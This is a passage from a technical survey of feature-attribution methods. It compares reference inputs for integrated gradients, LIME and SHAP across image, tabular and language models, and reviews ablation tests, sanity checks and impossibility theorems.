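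Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared the two kinds of removal on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They painted 16-by-16-pixel patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. When half of each photograph was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions over the whole set were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter of each photograph covered, its predictions had little to do with the original ones. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for this effect, in which the network responds to the black squares themselves as well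 as to the loss of what they cover.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME removes patches by painting over them, so Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-scored patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. For ViT-S they agreed perfectly, but this proves little because its patches were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no colour.

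An ablation test gives better evidence. The researchers removed the patches ranked highest by each of four sets of LIME scores: the network's own, those of a second network with the same architecture but a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random scores. ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast for all four. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest with its own scores, then with those of the second network, and much more slowly with the other two.

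They also retrained both networks with half the patches missing from every training picture. Black patches then disrupted ResNet-50 much less, and its own LIME scores did best in the ablation test. ViT-S behaved much as before. This is the strongest argument for dropping tokens, because dropping them did little harm to the original ViT-S even though it had not been trained on incomplete sets of patches either. Retraining solves the problem for ResNet-50, but the explanations then describe the retrained network and not the original.

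Dropping tokens works for LIME and Shapley values, which only need the model's output with some features removed. It doesn't work for integrated gradients, which needs a vector as the starting point of its path, because a deleted token has no vector.

### Four ways to remove a word

Language models also read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each into an embedding. There are four main ways to remove a word.

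| Replacement | What the model receives | Does it occur in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A position whose numbers are all 0 | Not normally |
| Padding token | Filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long | Yes, but software normally tells the model to ignore it |
| Mask token | A marker for a hidden word | Only in models that learn by filling gaps |
| Nothing (deletion) | A shorter text | Short texts do, but this one may be ungrammatical or mean something else |

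Deleting "good" from "the film was not good" leaves a fragment, while deleting "not" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in output then reflects both the loss of a word and the effect of the new wording.

In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues for using the mask token rather than padding as the baseline. The mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word, so ideally it is about equally close to all of them, whereas the untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.

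### Keeping the path near real words

Even with a good reference, integrated gradients runs the model on points between the reference and the word, which may not match any real word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the reference at (0, 0), "good" at (4, 2) and "fine" at (3, 0). The midpoint of the straight path to "good" is (2, 1), which is about 1.4 from the nearest word, "fine".

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. At each step they search the current word's neighbours for the next point. Here they could use "fine" unchanged, because both its numbers lie between those of the reference and those of "good". They move any number outside that range back inside it, so that every number changes in only one direction along the path. For DistilBERT, a small language model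 that classified film reviews as positive or negative, this reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229. They used a padding reference and report that their method beat the other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. A later variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looks for words near each.

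Enguehard objects instead that integrated gradients moves every word at once, so the sentence halfway along may mean something quite different even if each point is near a real word. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. An average sentence in one of the datasets had about 25 words and so needed about 25 paths. With 10 steps per path, the sequential method did better in ablation tests than ordinary integrated gradients with 250 steps, which takes about as much computation.

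The method turns out to be simpler than it looks. Completeness holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \phi_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i),$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers in word $i$'s embedding and $\bar{x}^i$ is the sentence with a mask in place of word $i$. Before the scores are rescaled, a word's score is therefore just the drop in output when a mask replaces it. Two runs of the model would give that drop exactly, with no gradients. The scores of all the words no longer add up to the difference between the sentence and a fully masked one. They can also miss words that back each other up. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either would be enough for a positive verdict, masking one at a time changes nothing and both score zero.

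The choice of reference had a larger effect than the bent path. Enguehard ran all three methods with both tokens. The table shows how far the probability of the predicted class fell on one set of film reviews when the top-scored 20% of words were removed, so a larger number is better.

| Method | Reference | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
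| Discretized | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

The discretized path beats the straight one for all three models when the baseline is the padding token, but loses for all three when it is the mask token. The same reversal occurs on this measure in the other two datasets, for a total of nine cases out of nine. A method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and so uses no baseline, got nearly the same results both times, which suggests that the explanations changed and not the test. The sequential method depends less on the token, probably because it never has more than one unusual position at a time.

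A mask reference is still not entirely familiar to these models. BERT learned by filling in masked words in otherwise intact sentences, but integrated gradients starts from a sentence in which every word is masked, so the model has no context to fill them in from.

### A learned "no information" state

Diffusion language models come closer to being trained on every degree of absence. Training masks each token with a probability that varies from near 0 to near 1, and the model learns to restore the original tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, partly to give it a trustworthy reference. They define a token's importance as how much the output changes when the token is replaced by a mask, and compute the scores using integrated gradients from the mask embedding.

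Madsen and colleagues base their argument on a condition they call validity, which requires the model to have been trained on the altered inputs used to define an explanation. Otherwise, the change in output may reflect how the model extrapolates rather than what the word contributed. Autoregressive models, the standard kind, are trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. They aren't trained on text with words missing, so Madsen and colleagues conclude that these models have no natural reference. Zero embeddings and padding don't provide one, because the model hasn't been trained to treat either as an absence of information.

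The argument is sound for the two ends of the path, but Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made of states the model was trained on. The training inputs contain masks and words, but no blends such as 40% mask and 60% word. Their four interpretability metrics don't resolve this problem, because they all assess the human-readable concepts built into the model rather than the input scores.

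A learned mask stands for a hidden word, which the model predicts from the rest of the sentence. In "New [hidden] City", a good model will recover "York", so masking "York" may change the output very little. The mask therefore acts somewhat like the conditional value function, which uses the present features to infer the absent ones. A low score for "York" may satisfy people who want to know what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model used the word.

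### Zeros and padding in autoregressive models

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores based on the gradient at the actual input, which need no reference. In one example, a LLaMA model predicts somebody's politics, and the gradient score picks out the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero reference instead gives most of the weight to the first few tokens. About 1% of the way along the path, where the input is close to zero, the gradients are very large and fall off roughly exponentially after the first tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. These large gradients dominate the sum that integrated gradients takes along the path.

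This diagnosis covers a single sentence. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its attribution vector, whereas the usual score sums the vector's entries, so positive and negative entries can cancel. Some of the weight on early tokens might have disappeared through this cancellation.

They then tested the methods on six models and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and of a German-to-English translation. They replaced the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero embeddings and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. One of their own scores performed significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients performed better in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B, and one was inconclusive. As a check, they repeated the test with padding embeddings, which they made the model read instead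 of ignore. Here are three of the combinations, where a larger fall is better.

| Model and task | Replacement in the test | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Best Jacobian Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| | Padding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zero | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| | Padding | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zero | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
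| | Padding | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.37 |

Integrated gradients lost its only win, and a Jacobian Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation. The LLaMA and Qwen results support this, since the Jacobian Scopes stayed ahead under both replacements. The Gemma results are less reassuring because a large lead over integrated gradients on Gemma-3 1B became a tie. That lead therefore reflects how the model handles zeros as much as it reflects the two methods.

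Padding also means different things in different models. Qwen's padding token doubles as its end-of-text marker, so the model has presumably learned a good deal about it, but as a sign that a text has finished.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* avoids removal tests. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five language models passages that contradict what the models already know, such as a claim that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight the passage. Integrated gradients did this poorly in most settings. When there were two passages, it tended to favour the later one, the opposite of the early-token bias in the "Columbia" example. Attention sinks therefore can't be the only cause of its poor performance, and the result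 does not show how much the reference contributes.

### Measured effects in current models

Integrated gradients does better when a baseline of zero represents absence. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a hint in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. The models judged who was at fault in everyday moral disputes, with or without a hint that the narrator was at fault. They trained a small module that edits the model's internal activations at each token, so that the model without the hint predicts the next words as if the hint were present, and vice versa.

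They used integrated gradients to divide the benefit of the edits among the tokens. If $z$ is the full set of edits and $\ell$ measures the remaining mismatch in predictions, the benefit is $\ell(0) - \ell(z)$. The reference, $z = 0$, is the model running normally. For each text they took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, switched each off in turn, and measured how much worse the match became. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, where 1 would mean the same order. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53.

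So the scores give information beyond the size of the edit, but not enough to replace the measurement. Some of the gap between scores and measurements is expected, because integrated gradients averages over states in which all the edits are partly on, while the test switches off one edit and leaves the others fully on. The test also mixes five top edits with five random ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among the top edits alone. Im and colleagues scored edits to activations, so their result does not carry over to input words, which have no equally natural zero in these models.

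### When a learned reference is available

A reference learned in training largely solves the problem when the model was trained on the same kind and amount of missing input that the explanation uses. Masking one word at a time in BERT meets this condition fairly well, and masking any share of the words in a diffusion model should too. Nobody has shown that the condition holds for the steps between mask and word. Comparing outputs with and without the mask avoids those steps.

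Most large language models are autoregressive and have no such state. Further training with masks could add one, but as with ResNet-50, the explanations would then describe the new model. People who can reach a model only through its text interface cannot insert an embedding and can only delete or rewrite words. For them, comparing two complete prompts that somebody might have written, such as the moral dispute with and without the hint, is more dependable. This comparison gives the effect of the whole change but does not determine how to divide that effect among the words.

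## Can tests or theory identify the right reference input?

Every reference described so far has an argument in its favour, and the arguments conflict. Researchers have tried to resolve the conflict with experiments and proofs that would single out one reference.

### Ablation tests on images

An ablation test removes the features with the highest scores, which should change the model's output most if the scores are right. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies this test to Inception V4, using 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked each photograph's pixels by their scores against a given reference, removed a growing share of them, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the network's output for the correct class. A reference counted as better if the output fell faster. They used a random ranking as a control.

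The test replaced removed pixels with a mean value in one run and with blurred pixels in another. Averaging over references drawn from uniform noise or training images did better than most alternatives. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test replaced removed pixels with blurred ones.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so alike that removing one leaves most of its information in place. A second test therefore removed a growing square around the centre of mass of the scores (the average pixel position, weighted by score). All the references did about equally well on it, and only slightly better than random scores. Sturmfels and colleagues suspect this is because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph, where the centre of mass of random scores also tends to fall.

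They gave every reference 500 samples, although a plain colour needs fewer samples than a distribution to reach the same accuracy. They also tried only one blur strength and one width of Gaussian noise, and call these choices somewhat arbitrary.

### The same kind of test on tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets. The datasets had between 11 and 561 features and covered people's movements, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam email and the risk that a defendant reoffends. They compared six references under integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. (The last two pass scores backwards through a network and also compare the input with a reference.) They then replaced the top-scored features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, a gauge of accuracy that remains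 informative when one class is rare.

Uniform noise and the maximum distance reference often failed to beat a random control here, although uniform noise was one of the best references for photographs. Samples from the training data and Gaussian noise around the input generally did well. So did the constant and blurred references, which gave almost identical results. No reference was best everywhere, and on the fraud data all of them did equally well.

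Haug and colleagues think that uniform noise may imitate tabular data poorly. Most people's incomes, for example, lie near the bottom of the possible range, so a uniform draw would usually produce a very high income. The maximum distance reference may likewise be an outlier. They suggest that scores are more useful when the reference follows the data more closely. The success of the constant reference fits this idea, because zero is the average of their standardised features.

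The two studies differ in more than their data. Haug and colleagues deliberately used networks with a single hidden layer, because deeper ones tend to smooth out noise in the input. For KernelSHAP, they used a support vector machine. They also used different replacement values and a different measure of damage. The reversal therefore shows that a ranking of references may not carry over to a new setting, but it doesn't show which difference caused the change.

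### The test needs a reference of its own

An ablation test has to replace the features it removes with other values, so running one requires choosing a reference input, which is the choice the test is supposed to settle. Take the loan model, 2 × income + savings, and the applicant rated 14 (income 5, savings 4). Income ranked first against (0, 0), and savings ranked first against the average applicant, (4, 1). One could try to decide between these rankings by removing each feature and observing how the rating changes.

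| Replacement values | Rating without income | Rating without savings | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 10 | Income |
| (4, 1) | 12 | 11 | Savings |

Each reference performs best when its own values serve as the replacement, so the choice of replacement determines which reference comes out ahead. This result was certain in advance because the model is linear, as in Chen and colleagues' test on loan defaults.

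In deep networks, a reference benefits less reliably from resembling the values the test uses to replace features. The blurred reference did especially well under blurring, as expected, but uniform noise did badly on tabular data even though the test also used random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether the uniform reference would do even better if uniform noise replaced the pixels, but left that experiment to others.

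Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. They varied how the test replaced pixels, using noise, fixed values, shuffled patches and other options, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly. They also proved that the ranking depends on the replacement in linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's coefficient times its value, so methods that rank features by this product, such as integrated gradients with a zero reference, score best. Adding uniform noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the coefficient, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best instead.

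The insertion game, which adds pixels to an empty image, gave steadier rankings. But about 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data, so Picard and colleagues attribute the steadiness to how networks handle such images. DiffID, which combines insertion and deletion, has both problems to some degree.

A good replacement would remove information without producing an out-of-distribution input, and none of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. A generative model that paints a plausible filling can fail to remove the information. With the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, it paints new snow where the old snow was, so the feature that the classifier relies on remains. Picard and colleagues' own replacement, an image optimised until the network's last layer receives only zeros, achieved a better compromise. But it looks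 different for every network, and it defines absence by the network's response, much as FRInGe does.

In medical research, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) also reports that ablation results varied with the replacement value and that no clear criterion favoured one value. The researchers included a map constructed so that a sound test should rate it highly, but it did not consistently rank near the top. They concluded that ablation tests did not meaningfully measure quality in their setting.

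How much is removed can matter as much as what replaces it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound video to estimate the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Removing the ventricle, the pumping chamber, from the whole clip instead of from two annotated frames reversed the conclusion about whether the model uses it. The study does avoid one form of circularity, because the region to remove is chosen from the annotation, independently of the attribution under test.

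### Why looking at the pictures is not enough

People can also judge references by whether the explanation highlights the object in the photograph. This assumes that the network recognises the object the way a person would. Sturmfels and colleagues built a counterexample from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They set the brightness of the top left corner of each image to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit, so the corner is black for a 0, dark grey for a 3 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate.

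They then compared two explanations. An edge detector with some smoothing traced the outline of the digit without using the network. Expected gradients, with training images as references, highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, even though most people would prefer the explanation that traced the outline.

That check was convincing because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where to look. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which parts the network uses, so an explanation that looks wrong may correctly describe a network that works in an unexpected way.

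### Retraining after removal

In an ablation test, the output may fall because information is missing or because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has trained on altered images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

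Retraining a model after removing pixels or features can greatly change its accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Hooker and colleagues also tested the worst possible ranking on a synthetic dataset with 4 informative features out of 16, removing the 12 useless features first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless features were gone.

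On three collections of photographs, integrated gradients with a black reference and the plain gradient both did worse than a random ranking at every share of pixels removed. Squaring the scores before ranking, so that strongly negative scores also count as important, brought both methods slightly above random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores of many noisy copies of each image, did far better.

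ROAR measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is retrained without a feature, which may differ from how much the original model used that feature. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses only the first of two highly correlated features. A correct explanation would give all the credit to the first, but a model retrained without it could use the second and do nearly as well, so the explanation would look bad. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop once all the redundant features are gone.

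Retraining can also go wrong because the gaps themselves carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test cuts a hole on the left or on the right. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad result. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the shape of the removed region and $x'$ the altered image, the information about the class that remains in the altered image is

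$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third term can offset the second, but it vanishes when the hole's exact location is visible, as when the removed pixels are painted a colour used for nothing else. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the hole so that its outline is hard to detect. Their version, ROAD, gave more consistent rankings and also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

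Another bias concerns how smooth the explanation is. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared removing scattered random pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle. Neither method uses any information from the model. The table shows the accuracy after retraining, where lower counts as better.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
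|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A random rectangle contains no information about the network, but removing it destroys far more of the picture than removing scattered pixels does. Song and colleagues then blurred the score maps from several attribution methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD.

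They also prove with a small example that a better ROAR result need not mean a better explanation. Suppose there are two features, each an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first. A map that always ranks the first feature highest gets a perfect ROAR result, because removing that feature leaves nothing that helps predict the label. The map would get the same result even if the model being explained used only the second feature.

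This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and it makes references harder to compare. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A reference that produces smoother maps has an advantage in these tests, whether or not its scores describe the network better.

### Randomising the model

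Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest test, only of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and checked whether the explanations changed. In a second version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy, and compared its explanations with those of a properly trained network.

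The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its pictures hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost at once.

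The factor $x_i - x'_i$ largely explains this. With a black reference, it equals the input image, so the image remains visible in the scores whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly strong for handwritten digits, where the black background scores zero under any weights. The signs of the scores depend partly on the gradients, so they do change with the weights. Pictures of absolute scores, such as those of Sturmfels and colleagues, discard the signs, even though they were the part of the explanation that changed most clearly.

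Passing the test is weak evidence for a reference. Lin and colleagues report that methods based on removing features reliably pass it, so it does little to distinguish between those methods. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Sturmfels and colleagues altered the digits again, scattering noise over each image and using its intensity to encode the digit. Expected gradients then produced matching explanations for an untrained network and one with over 99% accuracy. The method was working, but on these images a correct explanation of the trained network happens to look like an explanation of a random one.

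*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) confirms that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the data. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its pictures highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

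### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that using attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use scores this way. In one study of clinical trials, for instance, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the comparison of patients' survival.

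Their theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties.

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the output rises or falls with one feature within a distance $\delta$ of the input. They see only the scores $\phi$ and apply some rule $h(\phi)$, which gives the probability that they answer "falls". Let $F_0$ be the set of models with a particular rising behaviour near the input, and $F_1$ the set with a particular falling behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case on each set:

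$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is thus the guaranteed chance of answering "rises" correctly, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of answering "falls" correctly. A perfect rule would have 1 for both. The theorem is that, for every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

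A person who ignores the model and answers "falls" with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1 - \tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, which already meets this limit.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood of the input on the feature in question. A black image usually meets this condition, and a training set meets it if even one example lies outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot.

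The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Let the input be $x = 0.1$, and let the references be spread evenly between −1 and 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its score, which is $f(0.1)$ minus the average of $f$ over the references. The examples below use three functions and a neighbourhood from −0.1 to 0.3.

| Function | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Score | Behaviour near 0.1 |
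|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Rises |
| $-t$, but never above 0.106 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Falls |
| $t$, but never below −0.368 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Rises |

The first two functions have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. The second never rises between −1 and 1, yet its score is positive. Capping its output at 0.106 only affects inputs below −0.106, which are outside the neighbourhood, but it lowers the average output from 0 to −0.2 and so changes the score from −0.1 to 0.1. The third function is identical to the first near the input but has a score of zero.

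The general proof uses the same device. The model has the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follows a straight line outside it, on a side where some references lie. Changing the line's slope doesn't change the output at the input, but it does change the average output over the references, so the slope can be set to produce any score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same scores. Any rule then returns "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$, which gives the theorem.

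This argument holds for any choice of references, as long as some of them are far enough away. Replacing a black image with training data, noise or an average changes which pairs of models share a score, but such pairs always exist.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem concerns what their scores reveal about the model. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe it when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of that kind, showing that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete.

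### Does it happen in practice?

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained models might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues first checked a family of simple functions, $f(x) = a x^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$. For $n = 2$, the input $x = 1$, and references with mean 0 and mean square ¾, the score is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs disagree when $a$ is between ½ and 4. If $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, that happens 31% of the time. For the whole family, under similar conditions on the references, they prove that the sign is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time.

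They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 inputs. The two tasks were to predict from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

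SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, were sometimes much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was close to guessing. The features there were single pixels, and a small change to one pixel has little effect for a method to detect.

For integrated gradients, they compared a reference with all features at zero and one with every feature at its minimum. Zero was generally worse, and both often performed close to guessing. In the tabular data, standardisation had made zero the average of each feature, and average references did well in Haug and colleagues' ablation tests. So a reference can do well on one test and badly on another, even with the same type of data.

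The factor $x_i - x'_i$ probably explains the difference. When the reference is the minimum, the factor is never negative, so any nonzero score has the same sign as the average gradient. When the reference is the average, the factor is negative for every feature below average. In the loan model, an applicant with savings of 0.5 gets a savings score of −0.5 when the reference is the average of 1, although more savings would raise the rating. In Bilodeau and colleagues' first task, a higher score counts as evidence that raising the feature helps, so the task would give the wrong answer here even though the model is linear. Someone who knew the model was linear could divide the score by $x_i - x'_i$ and recover the coefficient. Part of the poor performance therefore comes from reading the raw sign as the effect of raising the feature, but Bilodeau and colleagues point to published work that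 reads it this way.

They stress that without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance which reference is right for a task.

### Questions the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns predictions about changes near the input. It does not undermine using the scores to explain why the model gave this output rather than the reference's. In the table of three functions, the falling function's score of 0.1 is correct in that sense, because its output at 0.1 is 0.1 higher than its average output, but it would be a mistake to read the score as a slope.

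It also leaves room for nearby references. If the only reference lies slightly below the input and inside the neighbourhood, a single feature's score is the change in output between the two points, which shows whether the output rose. But nearby references don't always give useful scores. Narrow Gaussian noise around the input almost always stays nearby, yet it gives scores that reflect curvature rather than slope, as the comparison with SmoothGrad showed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the question perfectly without a reference.

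The proof covers only marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof. The guarantee could improve if someone showed that training rules out the pairs of models the proof relies on. Their experiments give little reason to expect this for ordinary networks, though the experiments cover small models and modest datasets.

### Asking the model directly

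Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about how the output would change by changing the input and running the model. To test whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one tries $n$ random values in that range, keeps the other features fixed, and reports a dependence if any value changes the output. This test never reports a dependence that doesn't exist, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time.

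It can miss a dependence if all the trials happen to fall where the output is flat. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the aim is to detect changes of at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs of the model give 92% sensitivity. If the output can change ten times as fast, the fraction falls to 0.04, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes 57 runs.

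The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the same settings with $L = 1$ require roughly 20,000 runs. A full photograph would require too many runs unless the pixels are grouped. The analyst must also choose the range of values and which features to hold fixed, and some of the resulting inputs may be unrealistic.

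Those choices are easier than choosing a reference, because the question usually specifies them. A declined applicant who asks whether saving another $10,000 would be enough has already named the feature and the amount. Running the model once with the higher savings answers the question.

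## BayesLIME and BayesSHAP: credible intervals for explanations

Changing one value and rerunning the model tests one feature. Scoring every feature at once usually requires estimating the scores from random perturbations, and the estimates differ from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) gives an example in which LIME explained the same random forest prediction 100 times on a breast cancer dataset, listing the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

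Slack and colleagues respond by attaching a credible interval to each score, a range that contains the score with a stated probability, given the perturbations and a statistical model. Their versions of LIME and KernelSHAP are called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME's scores for a defendant from 100 perturbations contradicted its scores from 2,000. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped after 100 perturbations, suggesting that these were too few to tell which feature mattered most. After 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

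### Why LIME's scores vary

LIME's scores depend on which perturbations are sampled, how large a neighbourhood they cover, and how well a linear model fits the output there.

*OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random draw of perturbations as the major source of instability. Drawing more of them helps, but *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know how many are enough without repeating the experiment. Each perturbation also requires a run of the model. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that these runs take up most of the time needed to produce an explanation, so people use fewer perturbations to save time, which makes the instability worse.

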